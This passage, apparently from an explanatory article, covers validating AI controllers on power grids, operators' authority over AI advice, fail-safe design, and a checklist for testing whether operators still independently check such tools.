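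Real emergencies are so rare that few versions of a controller retrained every week would ever face one, so engineers have to simulate emergencies. To show with 95 percent confidence that a version fails in less than one in 1,000 emergencies, they need about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, and they have to repeat the test for each new version. The controller's actions also bias the operating records. If it disconnects customers early, nobody can tell from the records whether the voltage would have recovered anyway.

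The organisations on the 2026 panel rejected continuous retraining on live grid data because a control room must be able to validate a model and reproduce its results. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, points out that American grid security standards were not written with frequently updated models in mind, which leaves open who approves each update. The Swiss designers avoided this question by calculating once how each inverter affects the voltage and keeping those values fixed, rather than letting their controller learn them from measurements.

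### How well is the boundary holding?

The fast layer looks secure for now. None of the in-service tools described here can change a relay setting or block a trip, so protection still acts if they fail. The Swiss controller shows how software that acts directly can also fail safely. If measurements stop for five minutes, it returns the inverters to a neutral setting, and inverters that receive no commands return to it on their own. NAES, a power plant operator, includes a defined way to revert safely in its principles for AI in plant equipment.

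The slow layer is less secure, although the operator keeps formal authority everywhere. As advocates of these tools argue, a person who has read a good summary can decide better than one facing hundreds of alarms. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 and the Imperial utility's operator in 2011 both lacked information that software could have shown them. But the operator's authority protects the grid only if the operator can find the tool's mistakes in time. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Checking such a system is harder for an operator who has two minutes than for an investigator who has weeks.

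*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that only analyse data to agents that call other software and coordinate several steps, including in restoration after a blackout. CAISO's system already includes agents that an event can trigger. They analyse and alert but do not switch anything, though a utility could widen their permissions without installing anything new.

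### Signs that a system has lost its separation

An engineer or inspector can test a particular system without settling the general argument:

- In a simulator, make the inner loop half as fast. If the layer above starts to oscillate, the gap between them was too small. A ratio of response times below about 4 is a warning unless the designer can state another stability condition and show that it holds.
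- Switch the learned layer off. The relays should still have settings that an engineer approved, and the equipment should go to a safe state without an instruction. If the settings would be wrong within minutes, protection has come to depend on the software.
- Compare the time operators take to approve advice with the time a proper check takes. If a check needs three minutes and most approvals come within 20 seconds, the software is making the decision.
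- Put wrong recommendations into training exercises. As with alarm drills, a handful of successes proves little, and 29 rejections in a row are a reasonable target. An operator who has never rejected any advice may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking, and this exercise tells the two apart.
- Pick a past event and ask which version of the software was running, which data it used and who approved it. If nobody can answer, changes are reaching the grid faster than people review them.
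- Follow one faulty sensor through the system. If it can cause the automatic action, shape the advice and also supply the display that the operator uses to check that advice, the operator is no longer an independent safeguard.
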